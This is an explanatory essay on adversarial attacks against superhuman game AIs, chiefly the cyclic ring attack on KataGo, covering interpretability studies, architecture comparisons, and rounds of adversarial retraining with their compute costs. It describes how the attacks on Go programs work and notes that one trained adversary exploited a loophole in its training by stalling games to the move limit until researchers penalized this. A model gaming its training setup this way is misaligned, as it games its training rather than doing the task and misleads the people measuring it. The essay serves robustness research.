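OpenAI Five played full five-against-five Dota 2, with a restricted choice of heroes, and beat the world champions in April 2019. OpenAI then opened it to the public for four days. Berner, Brockman and colleagues report the results in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). The program won 7,215 of 7,257 games, or 99.4%, and 29 of the 3,193 teams beat it at least once. Human teams abandoned 3,140 of the games it won, and its win rate without those games was 99.0%.

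The 42 losses are harder to interpret than the ones in 2017. Some teams must have won more than once, which might mean they had found a repeatable strategy or just that they were very good. We can't tell which from win counts alone, so we would need to look at how the teams won and whether weaker teams could copy them.

AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, trained against a league of agents instead of a single opponent. In December 2018 it beat the professional Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0. MaNa won a live rematch in January 2019, in which he repeatedly flew a few powerful units to the edge of AlphaStar's base. Each time, AlphaStar pulled its main army back in response, which gave him time to build a stronger army.

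This looks like a blind spot, since a human professional would probably have left a small defence behind. But MaNa's single win is weak evidence about the agents that had beaten him 5–0, because it came against a different, less experienced one. According to DeepMind's account of the rematch, this agent was a prototype that had trained for only seven days and had to move a camera around the map, while the earlier agents could see everything visible to them at once.

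### What human attempts can show

A win by a much weaker player is good evidence of a blind spot, especially if other people can repeat it. Such a win is often easier to interpret than one by a trained adversary, because a person can't memorise replies to millions of positions.

The win rates are much less informative. People choose which programs to play, when to stop and which games to publish. Under 1% of the teams in OpenAI's public matches won, but most were presumably playing normal Dota, so this is little evidence of how many could have won with the right strategy.

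Human failure to find an exploit is even weaker evidence that none exists. KataGo's users went three years without finding the cyclic attack, but most of them were trying to learn from the program and had no reason to look for ways to break it. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023), by FAR AI, which did much of the research, notes that the rings of stones used in the attack rarely occur in human games, although an attacker can create them reliably.

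The attack also gives the player very little sign along the way that it is working. Someone who leads Dota soldiers on a chase can see within minutes that something odd is happening, but someone building a ring against KataGo may have to play over 100 strange moves while KataGo still estimates its chance of winning at over 99%. Human testing will therefore tend to find weaknesses that are quick to notice and simple to repeat, and a program that survives it could still have others.

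### Are these programs superhuman?

The LessWrong post's original title was *Go has been un-solved*. Several readers objected that Go on a full-sized board had never been solved, because we don't know the result of perfect play. The author had meant that programs were no longer reliably better than people, and retitled the post to say that there are probably no superhuman Go programs.

One reader found the original title misleading for another reason. The reader argued that humans had beaten KataGo by carrying out a strategy that another program found using a large amount of compute, not by working one out themselves. The author replied that chess players also prepare with computers, and that if a computer finds a flaw in one of Magnus Carlsen's favourite openings and you use it to beat him, you have still won the game. The reader answered that if you found a winning line by querying a perfect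 simulation of Carlsen millions of times, it would be doubtful whether you had really beaten him.

The author has the better argument in Pelrine's case. A memorised list of moves would have been useless as soon as the program played something new. Pelrine had to understand the idea and apply it to positions he hadn't seen, as players do with any strategy they learn from a teacher. But the objection is right that his wins don't show that humans could have found the weakness unaided.

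The same reader doubted that the problem went beyond KataGo, since the adversary won so few games against other programs. A member of the team replied that even a 3.5% win rate against the world's top-ranked human would imply a rating in the world's top 250, yet this adversary loses to a weak amateur. The team member also mentioned Pelrine's win over Leela Zero, and the reader withdrew the point.

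In Scientific American's 2024 article *Can AI Be Superhuman?*, Adam Gleave, who helped lead the attacks on KataGo, said that his team had started using the term "typically superhuman". David Wu said that strong Go programs are superhuman on average but not in the worst cases.

Both descriptions are more accurate than the post's title. KataGo beats the best humans in ordinary games, and Shin's need for a handicap is further evidence of that. But an average depends on the opponents, so Wu's description holds as long as most of them play normal Go. It would have been wrong on a server full of players who had learned Pelrine's attack.

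## Evidence from inside the networks and from other architectures

Tseng and colleagues point out that it is easy to explain to a novice how to defend a ring of stones. KataGo didn't learn how in tens of millions of games against itself. To find out why, researchers have examined what happens inside the network when a ring appears and trained networks of a different design to see whether they have the same weakness.

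### Breaking the ring

Wang and colleagues compared three pairs of nearly identical positions. One position in each pair contained a closed ring. In the other, they broke the ring by changing the colour of one stone or two adjacent stones, or by moving a stone one point over. They chose changes that left almost everything else the same, including which groups were alive, how many liberties they had, who was ahead and what the best next moves were, so a competent player would judge both positions the same way. In two of the pairs, many versions of the KataGo network, run without search, evaluated the positions very differently.

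KataGo probably doesn't fail just because the adversary's games look strange, since the board with the broken ring looks just as strange and KataGo evaluates it differently. David Wu, KataGo's creator, tried similar edits on many positions from the adversary's games. He reports in a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* that the error goes away when he breaks the ring, even if he leaves the group inside it surrounded.

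Wang and colleagues then looked for where in the network the difference arises. The network processes the board in about 40 successive layers. Each layer they examined has 256 channels, and each channel is a 19-by-19 grid with one number for every point on the board. The numbers for the two boards were fairly similar at layer 25, but at layer 26 two or three channels differed strongly across the whole board, although only one stone had changed.

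The same channels stood out in all three pairs, though less strongly in the third, where the ring was safe from capture anyway. They did not stand out in a control pair, where the ring was already open and the changed stone had no effect on it.

Wang and colleagues also ran nine saved versions of KataGo on one of the ring positions. The last two had trained on extra positions with rings, which Wu added after the attack became known. These two differed from the network the adversary had trained against much more than the other six did. The gap became large at around layer 21. At layer 26 it was concentrated in the channels that had responded to breaking the ring, so retraining the network and breaking the ring had similar effects there.

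These channels are probably involved in the misjudgement, but the study can't show that they cause it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the problem may start in an earlier layer, since the retrained networks had already diverged by this one. The channels may also reflect KataGo's judgement of who is winning rather than the ring itself. KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently, so any channel related to the evaluation would have changed too. The fainter response to the safe ring fits this explanation. The study also compared only three pairs of positions.

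A better test would be to copy the numbers in these channels from the board with the broken ring to the board with the closed ring and see whether KataGo's evaluation improves. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* reports similar tests on Leela Zero, though for a different problem.

That problem was the ladder, a chase in which the defender has only one move that might escape and the attacker has only one that continues the threat. These moves repeat diagonally across the board, often for dozens of turns, until the defender reaches the edge or connects to a friendly stone, so a single stone on the far side of the board can decide the result. One channel near the very start of Leela Zero's network was overwhelmingly important for judging whether such a stone would rescue the defender.

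Leela Zero's network can therefore learn at least something about a feature that depends on distant stones, so the size of rings can't by itself explain why the network has trouble with them.

### Counting round a loop

Wu's explanation starts with how information moves through these networks. KataGo, like the other Go programs that people have beaten with the cyclic attack, is built mainly from convolutions. A convolution updates the numbers at each point using only that point and its immediate neighbours, so information travels one point at a time. Wu compares this to the game of telephone.

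Suppose the network needs to know how many liberties a group has. It could do this by passing subtotals from stone to stone. Let l(i) be the number of liberties next to stone i, and let m_t(i→j) be the subtotal that moves from stone i to its neighbour j at step t. All subtotals start at zero, and then

m_t(i→j) = l(i) + Σ m_{t−1}(k→i)

where the sum covers the stones k of the same group that touch i, apart from j. Leaving out j stops a subtotal from going straight back where it came from. To get the group's total at any stone, the network adds the stone's own liberties to the subtotals arriving from its neighbours.

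This works for a chain with two ends. For example, a line of 20 stones might have four liberties in total, each touching only one stone. The subtotals stop growing once they include everything up to the ends of the line, and every stone gets the correct total of four.

If the line is joined into a ring with the same four liberties, the subtotals no longer stop growing at an end. After 10 steps the total at each stone is about right, but after 40 steps the subtotals have gone round the ring twice in each direction. Each stone now has a total of at least 16, so a group that is four moves from capture looks very safe. Breaking the ring at any point would bring the total back to four, which is why the edited positions are good evidence for an error of this general type.

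To count correctly, the network would have to keep track of which stones it had already included. Wu notes that programmers make the same mistake when they write code to search a set of connected points and forget to mark the ones they have visited. Such code works only if the connections don't form a loop.

The correct method uses more of the network's capacity and is harder to learn, and the training games rarely require it. Wu estimates that large rings in real danger of capture occur naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games. In top professional play, a notable case comes up only every few years. Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, are extremely common, but the network needs only a few layers to recognise the whole shape.

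Wu's account therefore depends on two of the three possible causes. The architecture makes a faulty method easy to learn, and self-play produces too few rings to correct it. He was more than 70% confident that this was broadly right. He inferred it from how the networks behave and had not found such a counting mechanism inside one.

### Liberties or eyes

The LessWrong post expressed doubt that this explanation was complete, because KataGo solves other life-and-death problems in which a group has liberties on the inside. Wu replied that this success supports his explanation, since those problems don't involve a large ring.

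A more serious problem for the hypothesis is that KataGo shouldn't need to count liberties. Earlier Go programs sometimes failed to detect that a very large group was about to be captured, so Wu wrote ordinary code that counts liberties and gives the result to the network as an input. The simplest version of the hypothesis therefore implies that the network miscounts liberties despite receiving the count.

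Wu, commenting on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, suggests two ways round this. One is that strong players care less about a group's literal liberties than about how many moves the opponent would need to capture it. A group with two liberties may take three moves to capture if the opponent has to make a connection first. The network has to compute this number itself, and could still count parts of it twice.

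The other possibility is that the network may be miscounting eyes. If it counts part of an eye again on each pass around the ring, a group with one eye or none could seem to have two. In training, groups with two eyes live almost regardless of what surrounds them. A group with many liberties but no eyes can still die, so an inflated liberty count wouldn't justify much confidence. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at over 99% when its ring is in danger, which fits the eye explanation better. Wu also suggested that eyes would be easier to study, because a network only needs to count up to two.

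Wu gives an example of a different kind of mistake in *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Go Magic's edited version of an undated interview with the podcast All Things Go. Players often judge whether an eye is real by looking at the four points diagonal to it. If the opponent holds two or more of them, the eye is usually false, meaning the group will eventually have to fill it in. But a ring-shaped group known as a two-headed dragon can live with two eyes that both look false.

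A network that relied on the usual rule would classify this living group as dead, whereas the cyclic attack works because KataGo evaluates a dying group as alive. Double counting can't easily explain both errors, but the broader idea that the network uses local rules which break down on loops can. Wu said in the interview that people aren't entirely sure why networks make these mistakes.

Wang and colleagues show a position in which KataGo misjudged a ring that was still missing one stone. This fits the simple counting explanation poorly, because a literal count would stop at the gap. KataGo may treat the two sides of the gap as connected when the opponent can't separate them, as human players do, but nobody has tested this.

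### A Go program built on a transformer

If convolutions are to blame, a program without them should do better. A vision transformer is a network that can pass information between any two points on the board in a single layer. *Beyond the Board*, an article by FAR AI, explains that the researchers hoped this would help with rings too large for a convolution to cover.

The contrast with KataGo is a little less sharp than it sounds, because Wu had already added parts to KataGo's network that combine information from the whole board in one layer. He said in the podcast interview that this made it much stronger. But a summary of the whole board doesn't show which stones are connected.

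Nobody had trained a strong vision transformer for Go by self-play, so Tseng and colleagues trained one with 16 layers, using only its own games, over 563 GPU-days. It was slower to train than a convolutional network and weaker with the same amount of search. With 32,768 visits it reached the level of top humans, or just short of superhuman according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, and it won two of three games against professionals.

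The cyclic attack still worked against the transformer. Tseng and colleagues trained the original adversary further against it, and the transformer lost 78% of its games at 65,536 visits. The new adversary's rings tended to contain small groups on a crowded board. A human expert could copy the attack by hand. The transformer also misjudged rings on boards as small as 11 by 11.

The original adversary, with no extra training, beat the transformer in 2.5% of games at 512 visits. This is close to its results against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. The transformer was weaker at 512 visits than in the main test, but a novice-level player should still almost never beat it.

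Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolutions don't cause the weakness, though they allow that a much deeper transformer might not have it. They think self-play is a likely cause, because an agent that only plays against an opponent with the same habits may have little reason to explore.

The experiment shows that a program can have the weakness without convolutions, but not that convolutions make no difference. The transformer's training used under 4% as much compute as KataGo's, so it had fewer chances to learn about rings. A transformer has access to every point at once, but it must still learn to detect whether a chain of stones closes into a loop. It could learn to pass subtotals between neighbouring stones, as a convolutional network might, and if self-play hardly ever produces a large ring, training does little to push it towards a better method. I think the result supports missing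 coverage as an explanation and counts against the idea that the weakness comes from convolutions alone.

### A hybrid network

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, tested a network that mixes the two designs (this Wu is not KataGo's creator). The network, ResTNet, has seven convolutional blocks, with three transformer blocks placed at intervals between them. They compared it with a network of ten convolutional blocks. Both learned from the same million games between strong human players on an online server.

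The test against the cyclic adversary used 24 games from Wang and colleagues' website, starting from positions where a ring was already on the board. Each network played 30 games from each position and had to find the right moves to save the ring.

| Network | Games lost to the attack | Error in judging rings | Ladders judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 70.4% | 2.58 | 59.2% |
| ResTNet | 23.9% | 1.07 | 80.0% |

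The error column is the mean squared difference between the network's prediction of each point's final owner and the true owner, where 1 means Black and −1 means White. A network that answered 0 everywhere, favoring neither color, would have an error of about 1. By this measure, the convolutional network's predictions about rings were confidently wrong, while ResTNet's were still no better than answering 0 everywhere. ResTNet's average probably combines accurate predictions for some rings with very wrong ones for others.

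For the ladders, Ju and colleagues froze each network and trained a small extra output to predict whether the defender would escape. If the frozen network had learned nothing about ladders, the extra output would have had little information to base its predictions on. They tested it on 166,500 ladders, half of which ended in an escape, and counted an uncertain answer as wrong.

This is the best evidence that architecture matters, because both networks were trained on the same games, with the same few rings, but ResTNet handled rings much better. Part of the improvement may come from general strength, since ResTNet also won 60.9% of its games against a set of early KataGo networks, while the convolutional network won 53.6%.

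The ResTNet experiment is weak evidence that ResTNet is safe, because the adversary had trained against KataGo and never adapted to ResTNet. Tseng and colleagues' transformer lost only 2.5% of games to the original adversary, but even with far more search, it lost 78% to an adversary that had trained against it. ResTNet's 19-by-19 networks also learned from human games, so the experiment doesn't show what the same design would learn from self-play.

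KataGo released transformer networks in 2026. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*, an announcement from a Go analysis service that uses them, describes significantly stronger analysis at the same number of playouts and fewer misreads in complicated fights, but it gives no figures and doesn't mention rings. Even a good result on rings would be hard to attribute to the new design, because KataGo's training has included ring positions since December 2022. A fair test would be to train both designs on the same games and then train a new adversary against each.

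### Positions with known answers

In most Go positions nobody knows the best move for certain, so researchers have to judge KataGo's mistakes with more search or by asking an expert. Exact answers exist only for tiny boards and some special positions. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2024) uses a solver that can find perfect play in endgame puzzles with solutions more than 60 moves long. The solver identifies the stones that are certainly safe, divides the rest of the board into independent regions, and solves each region separately.

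This method can check KataGo's endgame play exactly, but it isn't well suited to the cyclic attack. A large ring whose safety is in doubt links the areas around it, so the solver couldn't treat them as independent.

Wang and colleagues built a position by hand in which Black has a winning strategy that is easy to prove. Black has several separate groups. Whenever White plays between two of them, Black must connect those two immediately, and otherwise can connect any pair. If Black keeps this up, the groups eventually join and capture a large white group. KataGo still lost 40% of games as Black when it played against itself.

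Wang and colleagues suspect that KataGo struggles because it has to respond correctly every time over a long sequence. If Black had to answer 20 threats, a 2.5% chance of missing each one would lose it about 40% of games. KataGo could therefore answer almost every threat correctly and still fail badly at a task that a person can do by following one rule. The failure is also consistent with missing training coverage, since the position would never come up in a normal game.

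Problem 120 in *Igo Hatsuyōron*, a famous problem from an 18th-century Japanese collection, gives more direct evidence about coverage. More than a dozen connected stones are in atari, but capturing them too early loses a larger fight. In the podcast interview that Go Magic adapted, Wu said that a program trained only on normal games is basically hopeless at this problem. He trained KataGo for a week on games that all began from the problem's position. Afterward, its moves matched most of the existing human analysis, and it found some that he hadn't seen there.

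Training on relevant games was enough to take the program from playing this position very badly to playing it very well. But Wu trained it on a single starting position, so its success doesn't show that it had learned a general idea it could use elsewhere.

### Which explanation fits best

Cycling has the least support. It predicts that the weakness should come and go across KataGo's saved versions, but the ordinary versions in the activation study responded to a ring in much the same way, though they all came from late in training. Wu also tried ring positions on Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, another independent replication of AlphaZero, and all three misjudged them as badly as KataGo did. This is hard to explain by when each program stopped training.

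Missing coverage and poor representation are harder to separate. ResTNet's results suggest that some designs learn more from the same few rings. The vision transformer's losses show that changing the design isn't enough by itself.

Wu's remarks in the podcast interview suggest that a neural network could need an enormous number of examples. Fights between groups vary in the number of liberties, the size of the eyes, whether the groups share liberties, and how many groups are involved. A person can often understand a ring from a few examples and apply the idea to all these cases. A network seems to need examples across many of the combinations, so there may always be one that it gets wrong.

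Poor representation could even cause cycling once somebody starts training against the weakness. A reader of the LessWrong post imagined a network that can't recognise rings in general. It might learn to treat rings in the top left corner as dangerous, lose to rings in the top right, and forget the first lesson while learning the second. An adversary that keeps adapting could start this cycle, but ordinary self-play wouldn't, because neither side has learned to attack a ring.

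## Experiments that retrain Go programs against their attackers

In December 2022, after the cyclic attack became public, David Wu began adding rings of stones to KataGo's training games to defend against it. Tseng and colleagues later retrained a KataGo network over nine rounds, against an adversary that adapted after each round. Both retrained programs defended well against the attacks they had trained on, but they still lost to new adversaries trained against them.

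### Three standards for a robust program

Tseng and colleagues use three definitions of robustness, because a program can do well on one and badly on another.

A program is human-robust if no opponent can make it commit a game-losing blunder that a person of ordinary skill would avoid. The test uses a hypothetical observer who knows everything about the game and can hand some of the program's decisions to a human player. The program fails if the human, without hindsight, consistently and intentionally gets a much better result. The observer chooses which decisions to hand over because the human would otherwise have to see every trap coming or outplay the program for the whole game.

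"Consistently" rules out lucky guesses, and "intentionally" rules out good moves made for bad reasons. For example, some beginners rush to capture stones that are already dead, which wastes moves but accidentally removes the bait that a cyclic attack needs. They lose this protection once they learn that they can leave dead stones alone.

Training-compute robustness is the cost of the cheapest successful attack:

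C(π, w) = the least compute that trains some σ to win at least a share w of its games against π

The adversary σ may not use more compute per move than the victim π. Nobody can try every way of training an adversary, so an experiment gives only an upper limit on C. The value of C(π, 50%) also can't exceed the compute used to train π, because any program wins half its games against itself. An attacker who could copy the program's weights would need no training compute, so this standard is useful only for attackers with gray-box access or less.

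Inference-compute robustness is how quickly a program's mistakes shrink as it searches more. Tseng and colleagues compare how the program's results improve with more visits when it plays the adversary and when it plays a copy of itself whose visits stay fixed. If the program needs more visits to beat a novice-level adversary than to beat its own copy, search is a poor way to correct the error.

### KataGo's own defence

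In December 2022, KataGo began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-written positions based on the original adversary's strategy. Players online kept finding other ring positions that KataGo misjudged. As Wu added these, the share of games starting from such positions grew to a few tenths of a percent. KataGo plays both sides from each position, so it practises attacking rings as well as defending them. Tseng and colleagues call this method positional adversarial training.

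Two months in, Wu wrote in a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* that the network's policy and value predictions had already changed dramatically in many of these positions and were still improving with each new network. Such a large effect from so little of this training supported his estimate of how rare large rings had been before.

By May 2023, KataGo beat the original adversary in 94.1% of 2,000 games without using any search, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*. The undefended network had lost every game under the same conditions. But this adversary stayed the same after the defence was built. The table shows the results after researchers trained new versions of the adversary against the defended networks. The adversaries always used 600 visits a move.

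| KataGo network | Adversary | KataGo's visits | Adversary wins | Adversary's training compute as a share of KataGo's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, undefended | original | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| May 2023 | retrained | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | "continuous" | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023 | "continuous" | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| May 2024 | "big" | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024 | "big" | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

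Tseng and colleagues calculate that the original attack used 10% as much compute as KataGo's training, rather than the 14% that Wang and colleagues gave, because they put KataGo's training compute higher. Their percentages also include the compute used to train the older adversaries that each new one started from.

The rising win rates at 4,096 visits don't mean that the defence was getting worse, because the adversaries had different starting points and amounts of training, KataGo's network design changed during 2023, and each win rate is only a lower bound on what an attacker could do. But the May 2024 network had received 4.7 times as much adversarial training as the May 2023 one and still lost most of its games to an adaptive attack.

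The defence was specific to the versions of the attack that KataGo had trained on, as the continuous adversary shows. This adversary could beat every KataGo network with the same design as the December 2023 one, back to the first in March 2023. Wu had been adding ring positions to the training throughout that time, but KataGo still couldn't handle this version of the attack. In February 2024 he added positions from the continuous adversary's games. Its win rate at 4,096 visits then fell from 65% against the December network to 3% against the May 2024 one.

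Tseng and colleagues responded by training the big adversary. They started from the adversary that had attacked the May 2023 network and trained it for another 293 GPU-days, less than 1% of the 41,511 GPU-days used to train the May 2024 network. They stopped while its win rate was still rising because games against a victim with that much search had come to require a lot of compute.

The big adversary also did well against older networks. It won 35% of its games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, compared with 27% for the continuous adversary, which had trained against that network for longer. The weakness must therefore have existed before the February 2024 update, and the continuous adversary had found a different one.

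### The same trap in new shapes

The original adversary built rings around groups of various shapes, but the continuous adversary almost always builds the same shape. Tseng and colleagues suspect that KataGo's retraining left fewer shapes that still worked, which pushed the adversary towards a narrow strategy. The big adversary makes a larger, oblong ring. *Positional adversarial training*, a page of annotated games on the team's website, includes a game in which KataGo, using 65,536 visits a move, closed the ring itself at move 198. That move lost the game, although the capture came 35 moves later.

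Pelrine tried to copy these new versions by hand. He needed more than 20 attempts with the continuous attack to beat the December 2023 network at 512 visits. Even when he built the right shape, KataGo kept detecting the danger near the end.

In the game Pelrine won, his last threat against the ring also threatened to cut off and capture a "tail" of stones attached to it, which made the move valuable for ordinary reasons. KataGo let him take the tail. It could still have saved the rest of the ring and stayed well ahead, but it played elsewhere. Pelrine and his colleagues suspect that KataGo searched less for an attack on the ring because capturing the tail already explained the move. The trained adversary doesn't seem to use this trick, so it may be exploiting something harder for people to see.

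The big attack was much easier to copy, and Pelrine won with it on his third attempt, against the same network at 4,096 visits. He aimed for a large ring and gave his surrounding groups plenty of liberties, so that KataGo would have to search further ahead to find the capture.

The defender can beat all of these attacks in the same simple way, by capturing the group inside the ring before the attacker captures the ring. The inner group has few liberties, and the attacker has no good way to defend it. Tseng and colleagues say an amateur could make the right decision practically every time, so every KataGo network they tested fails the human-robustness standard.

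### The gift attack

One of the new attacks doesn't use rings. To encourage exploration, Tseng and colleagues took an early version of the original adversary, from before it learned the cyclic attack, and trained it against the December 2023 network. This adversary learned to make KataGo give away two stones for no reason. It won 91% of games against the network at 512 visits, well above the 64 visits at which the network becomes superhuman. Its training used about 6% as much compute as KataGo's.

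The trick depends on the superko rule. It uses three points in a row inside the adversary's area, with a KataGo stone on the middle one. KataGo adds a stone at one end, and the adversary plays at the other end, capturing both KataGo stones. Normally KataGo could then play in the middle again and capture the adversary's single stone. But superko forbids this because it would return the board to its position before KataGo added the second stone. This gives the adversary time to make a second eye and save a group that should have died.

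In the first game on the team's website, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98% by move 24. It first offered the adversary two stones at move 206, when doing so was still harmless. The adversary then made an eye at the top of the board, which meant that offering stones there again would save the adversary's whole group. KataGo did so at move 344. It still appeared to be ahead, but it repeated the mistake on the left side at move 366 and lost.

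This blunder is strange because KataGo had trained with superko rules, and its network receives an input that marks the moves superko forbids. The gift would have gained nothing even without the rule.

Wu found that the network's predictions in these positions didn't change when he switched to a different version of the superko rule. In the comments on *Beyond the Board*, he suggests that the network has overgeneralised. The choice of superko rule matters in only a tiny fraction of positions, and similar shapes come up fairly often in ordinary games where the gift does no harm. The network has therefore had many chances to learn that the shape is safe and hardly any to learn the exception.

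The blind spot is only two or three moves deep, so search corrects it much more easily than it corrects the misjudgement of rings. The adversary's win rate drops sharply once KataGo uses more than about 1,024 visits. Pelrine managed the attack against KataGo without search, but failed in several attempts at 256 and 512 visits. KataGo has to search that part of the board enough to rate the gift highly but not enough to find what follows, which is hard for a person to arrange. A cyclic attack doesn't require this balance, because the attacker benefits when KataGo searches as little as possible near the ring.

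Wu found that older networks also misjudge the gift positions, so the ring training probably didn't cause the problem. However, the gift adversary didn't win a single game against the undefended 2022 network, even at four visits. The adversary seems to be good at steering one particular network into positions that others might also misjudge.

After Wu added positions from the gift games to KataGo's training, the May 2024 network won all 200 test games against the gift adversary at 512 visits. The adversary had not been retrained for those games, so we don't know whether retraining would have revived its attack, as it did the ring attack.

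The gift adversary also learned to exploit a loophole in its training by dragging games out with ko fights, in which the two sides capture single stones back and forth with other moves in between. At one stage, 59% of its games reached the 900-move limit, where the software scored the board as it stood. The researchers started counting these games as losses, which reduced the figure to 22%. They then penalized them more heavily than any normal defeat, and the stalling stopped. This kind of supervision is part of the work of finding a new attack, but the compute figures don't include it.

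### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's defence relied on hand-picked positions and a very small share of its games. Tseng and colleagues also tried a more intensive method they call iterated adversarial training. They began with the undefended 2022 network and the original cyclic adversary. In each round, they trained the defender against the latest adversary until the defender's win rate levelled off, then froze the defender and trained the adversary against it. Here, V1 to V9 are the defenders after each round, and A1 to A9 are the adversaries trained against them.

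The defender played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. It learned only from its own moves, so a self-play game yielded twice as many examples for the policy head, and games against the adversary supplied about a tenth of the data. In preliminary tests, the network often became much weaker at ordinary Go when self-play made up 80% or less of the data, and it learned to beat the adversary more slowly when self-play made up 95% or more.

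Every defender quickly learned to beat the adversary it was training against, winning over 95% of games at 256 visits. With at least 16 visits, it could usually beat all earlier adversaries as well. The defenders didn't forget one kind of ring while learning about the next, though a LessWrong reader had imagined they would. One likely reason is that their training data still included games from all previous rounds. The adversaries' old games dropped out of their training data within a round, but they could still beat the earlier defenders.

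The retrained programs rarely reached a 100% win rate, even against a familiar adversary that plays terrible Go apart from its one attack. They also stayed vulnerable when they used very little search.

Then the researchers trained A9 against the final defender, V9. A9 won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. V9 never trained against A9, so these games are the fairest test of what the previous rounds achieved.

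All nine adversaries attacked rings, but they varied the details. A1 made a small living group inside the ring and got the defender to make an eye. A2 made the inner group very large. A4 to A6 made it small again and changed the order of events, first claiming territory and then letting the defender come in and cut off the group that would become the bait. A7 and A8 used inner groups with one or more kos. A9 tried kos at first but later switched to a compact diamond of four stones.

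A person who knew how to beat one of these attacks would almost certainly know how to beat them all. The retrained programs had to learn each variation separately, or at least learning one helped them much less with the next than it would have helped a person.

A5, A6 and A8 did poorly against their own defenders at 16 visits or more, but A9 later beat every defender from V1 to V9, even at 4,096 visits. The earlier adversaries probably did poorly because they got stuck refining a mediocre attack, not because V5, V6 and V8 were safer than the other defenders. The defence would have looked much more effective if the experiment had stopped after round eight.

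### Attackers that had not seen the earlier rounds

A9 had trained for eight rounds against closely related defenders, but a real attacker might have access only to the finished program. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained two more adversaries against V9 without letting them play any of the intermediate defenders.

They started the atari adversary from the same early version that had produced the gift attack. It still ended up attacking rings, but in a new way. It first gets V9 to form bamboo joints, where two pairs of stones face each other across a one-point gap. This connection is normally very secure, because if the opponent plays in one half of the gap, the owner plays in the other. The adversary lets V9 build these joints into a large ring and surrounds it, leaving many of its own stones in atari along the way. It then threatens to split a joint. V9 could escape by capturing any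 of several stones, but it connects the joint instead. This fills the ring's last spare liberty, and the adversary captures the whole ring.

In one sample game from *Iterated adversarial training*, the first bamboo joint appeared at move 24 and the ring had emerged by move 102. The adversary then spent more than 100 moves closing in. V9 made its fatal connection at move 222 and lost the ring on the next move.

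The atari adversary won 81% of games against V9 at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. The other new adversary, which started from the original cyclic one, won 91% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096. The researchers named it the stall adversary because it passes for its first few moves. If V9 is White, it could pass in reply and win immediately because of komi, but one of KataGo's default settings prevents this. Switching the setting off defeats the adversary when it plays Black. Tseng and colleagues think the adversary would probably have found another ring attack if they had trained it with the setting off.

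The gift, atari and stall adversaries each used 600 visits against a victim with 512. This extra search doesn't explain their wins, because they still won between 13% and 29% of their games with no search.

The low win rates at 4,096 visits are evidence that the retraining helped, since the undefended network lost almost every game to the original adversary at that setting. By the inference-compute standard, V9 is fairly robust against these two attacks but not against A9, because it needs more visits to beat A9 than to beat a fixed copy of itself.

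The results also don't rule out an outside attacker succeeding against V9 at 4,096 visits. Both adversaries had stopped improving, but the original adversary had also made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search. Tseng and colleagues couldn't predict which training runs would break through. Like the atari and stall adversaries, A9 had trained against V9 only up to 512 visits, yet its attack still worked at 65,536.

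Without further training, A9 also beat KataGo's December 2023 network in 66% of games at 256 visits and 36% at 4,096, although that network had learned about rings in a completely different way. The two defences therefore shared some gaps.

### What attack and defence cost

Training the defender took far less compute than training the adversaries. Each of the nine rounds of defender training took between 8 and 85 GPU-days, for a total of 282. Training the adversaries took between 238 and 1,195 GPU-days a round and 5,114 in total, about 18 times as much. Training A9 alone took over three times as many GPU-days as all nine rounds of defender training.

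The ratio of 18 to 1 mainly shows how much less compute it takes to learn a defence against a known attack than to discover an attack. It is less favourable to the defender than it looks, because a defender has to find attacks before training against them. Producing V9 from the undefended network took 282 GPU-days of defence training and about 4,110 GPU-days for the adversaries A1 to A8, not counting the original adversary. An attacker who already had A8 would then need about 1,000 GPU-days to beat V9.

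Tseng and colleagues compare the compute used to train each attack with the victim's total training compute, which for V9 includes training the original KataGo and the earlier adversaries. Training A9 took 26% as much compute as V9, and training the atari adversary took about 5%.

Retraining also made the program somewhat weaker in ordinary play. With 4,096 visits each, the undefended network beat V9 in 66% of games, though V9 was still far stronger than any human. In principle, a Go program doesn't have to give up strength for safety, because a perfect player would have both. The loss may be partly due to the researchers switching off several features of KataGo's self-play that add variety, such as handicap games and changes to komi, to keep the experiment simple.

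### Does the defence generalise, or only raise the price?

A pessimistic reading of these results is that the network learns to recognise the examples it has seen rather than what a ring is, so an attacker can always change the shape. A more optimistic reading is that each round of training removes some weaknesses and makes the next attack harder, so enough rounds might produce a program that is safe in practice.

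Plenty of evidence supports the pessimistic reading. Adversaries A1 to A9 played variations that people find almost equally difficult, yet each one took new training to stop. KataGo's first year of training on ring positions did little against the continuous adversary, and training on the positions that stopped that adversary did little against the big adversary.

A fair test of generalisation is whether a defender improves against an attack it hasn't trained on. Tseng and colleagues played the continuous adversary, which had trained against KataGo's official networks, against each defender in their own nine-round experiment. The defenders got steadily better at beating it up to V4, so the network does learn something that carries over to new rings. The next five rounds of attack and defence added little, at least against this adversary.

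*Beyond the Board* reports that finding the new attacks took more compute than finding the one against the undefended KataGo. This is true of the attacks that work against deep search. Including the adversaries they started from, the big adversary took 3,671 GPU-days and A9 took 7,337, compared with 2,223 for the original. But KataGo's own training compute also grew, so the attack on the May 2024 network used 9% as much compute as its victim, compared with 10% for the first attack. These figures are upper limits, since nobody knows the least compute needed to attack any of these networks.

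Wu's reply to a reader of *Beyond the Board* helps explain why progress is slow. He argues that the particular ring an adversary ends up using isn't very meaningful, because there are combinatorially many kinds of ring position. Liberties and eye sizes vary, as in any fight between groups, but the ring's connections may also be solid or loose, and the group inside it may be alive, dead or unsettled. The ring may be racing to capture an outside group, trying to make eyes, or both, and it may even contain another ring.

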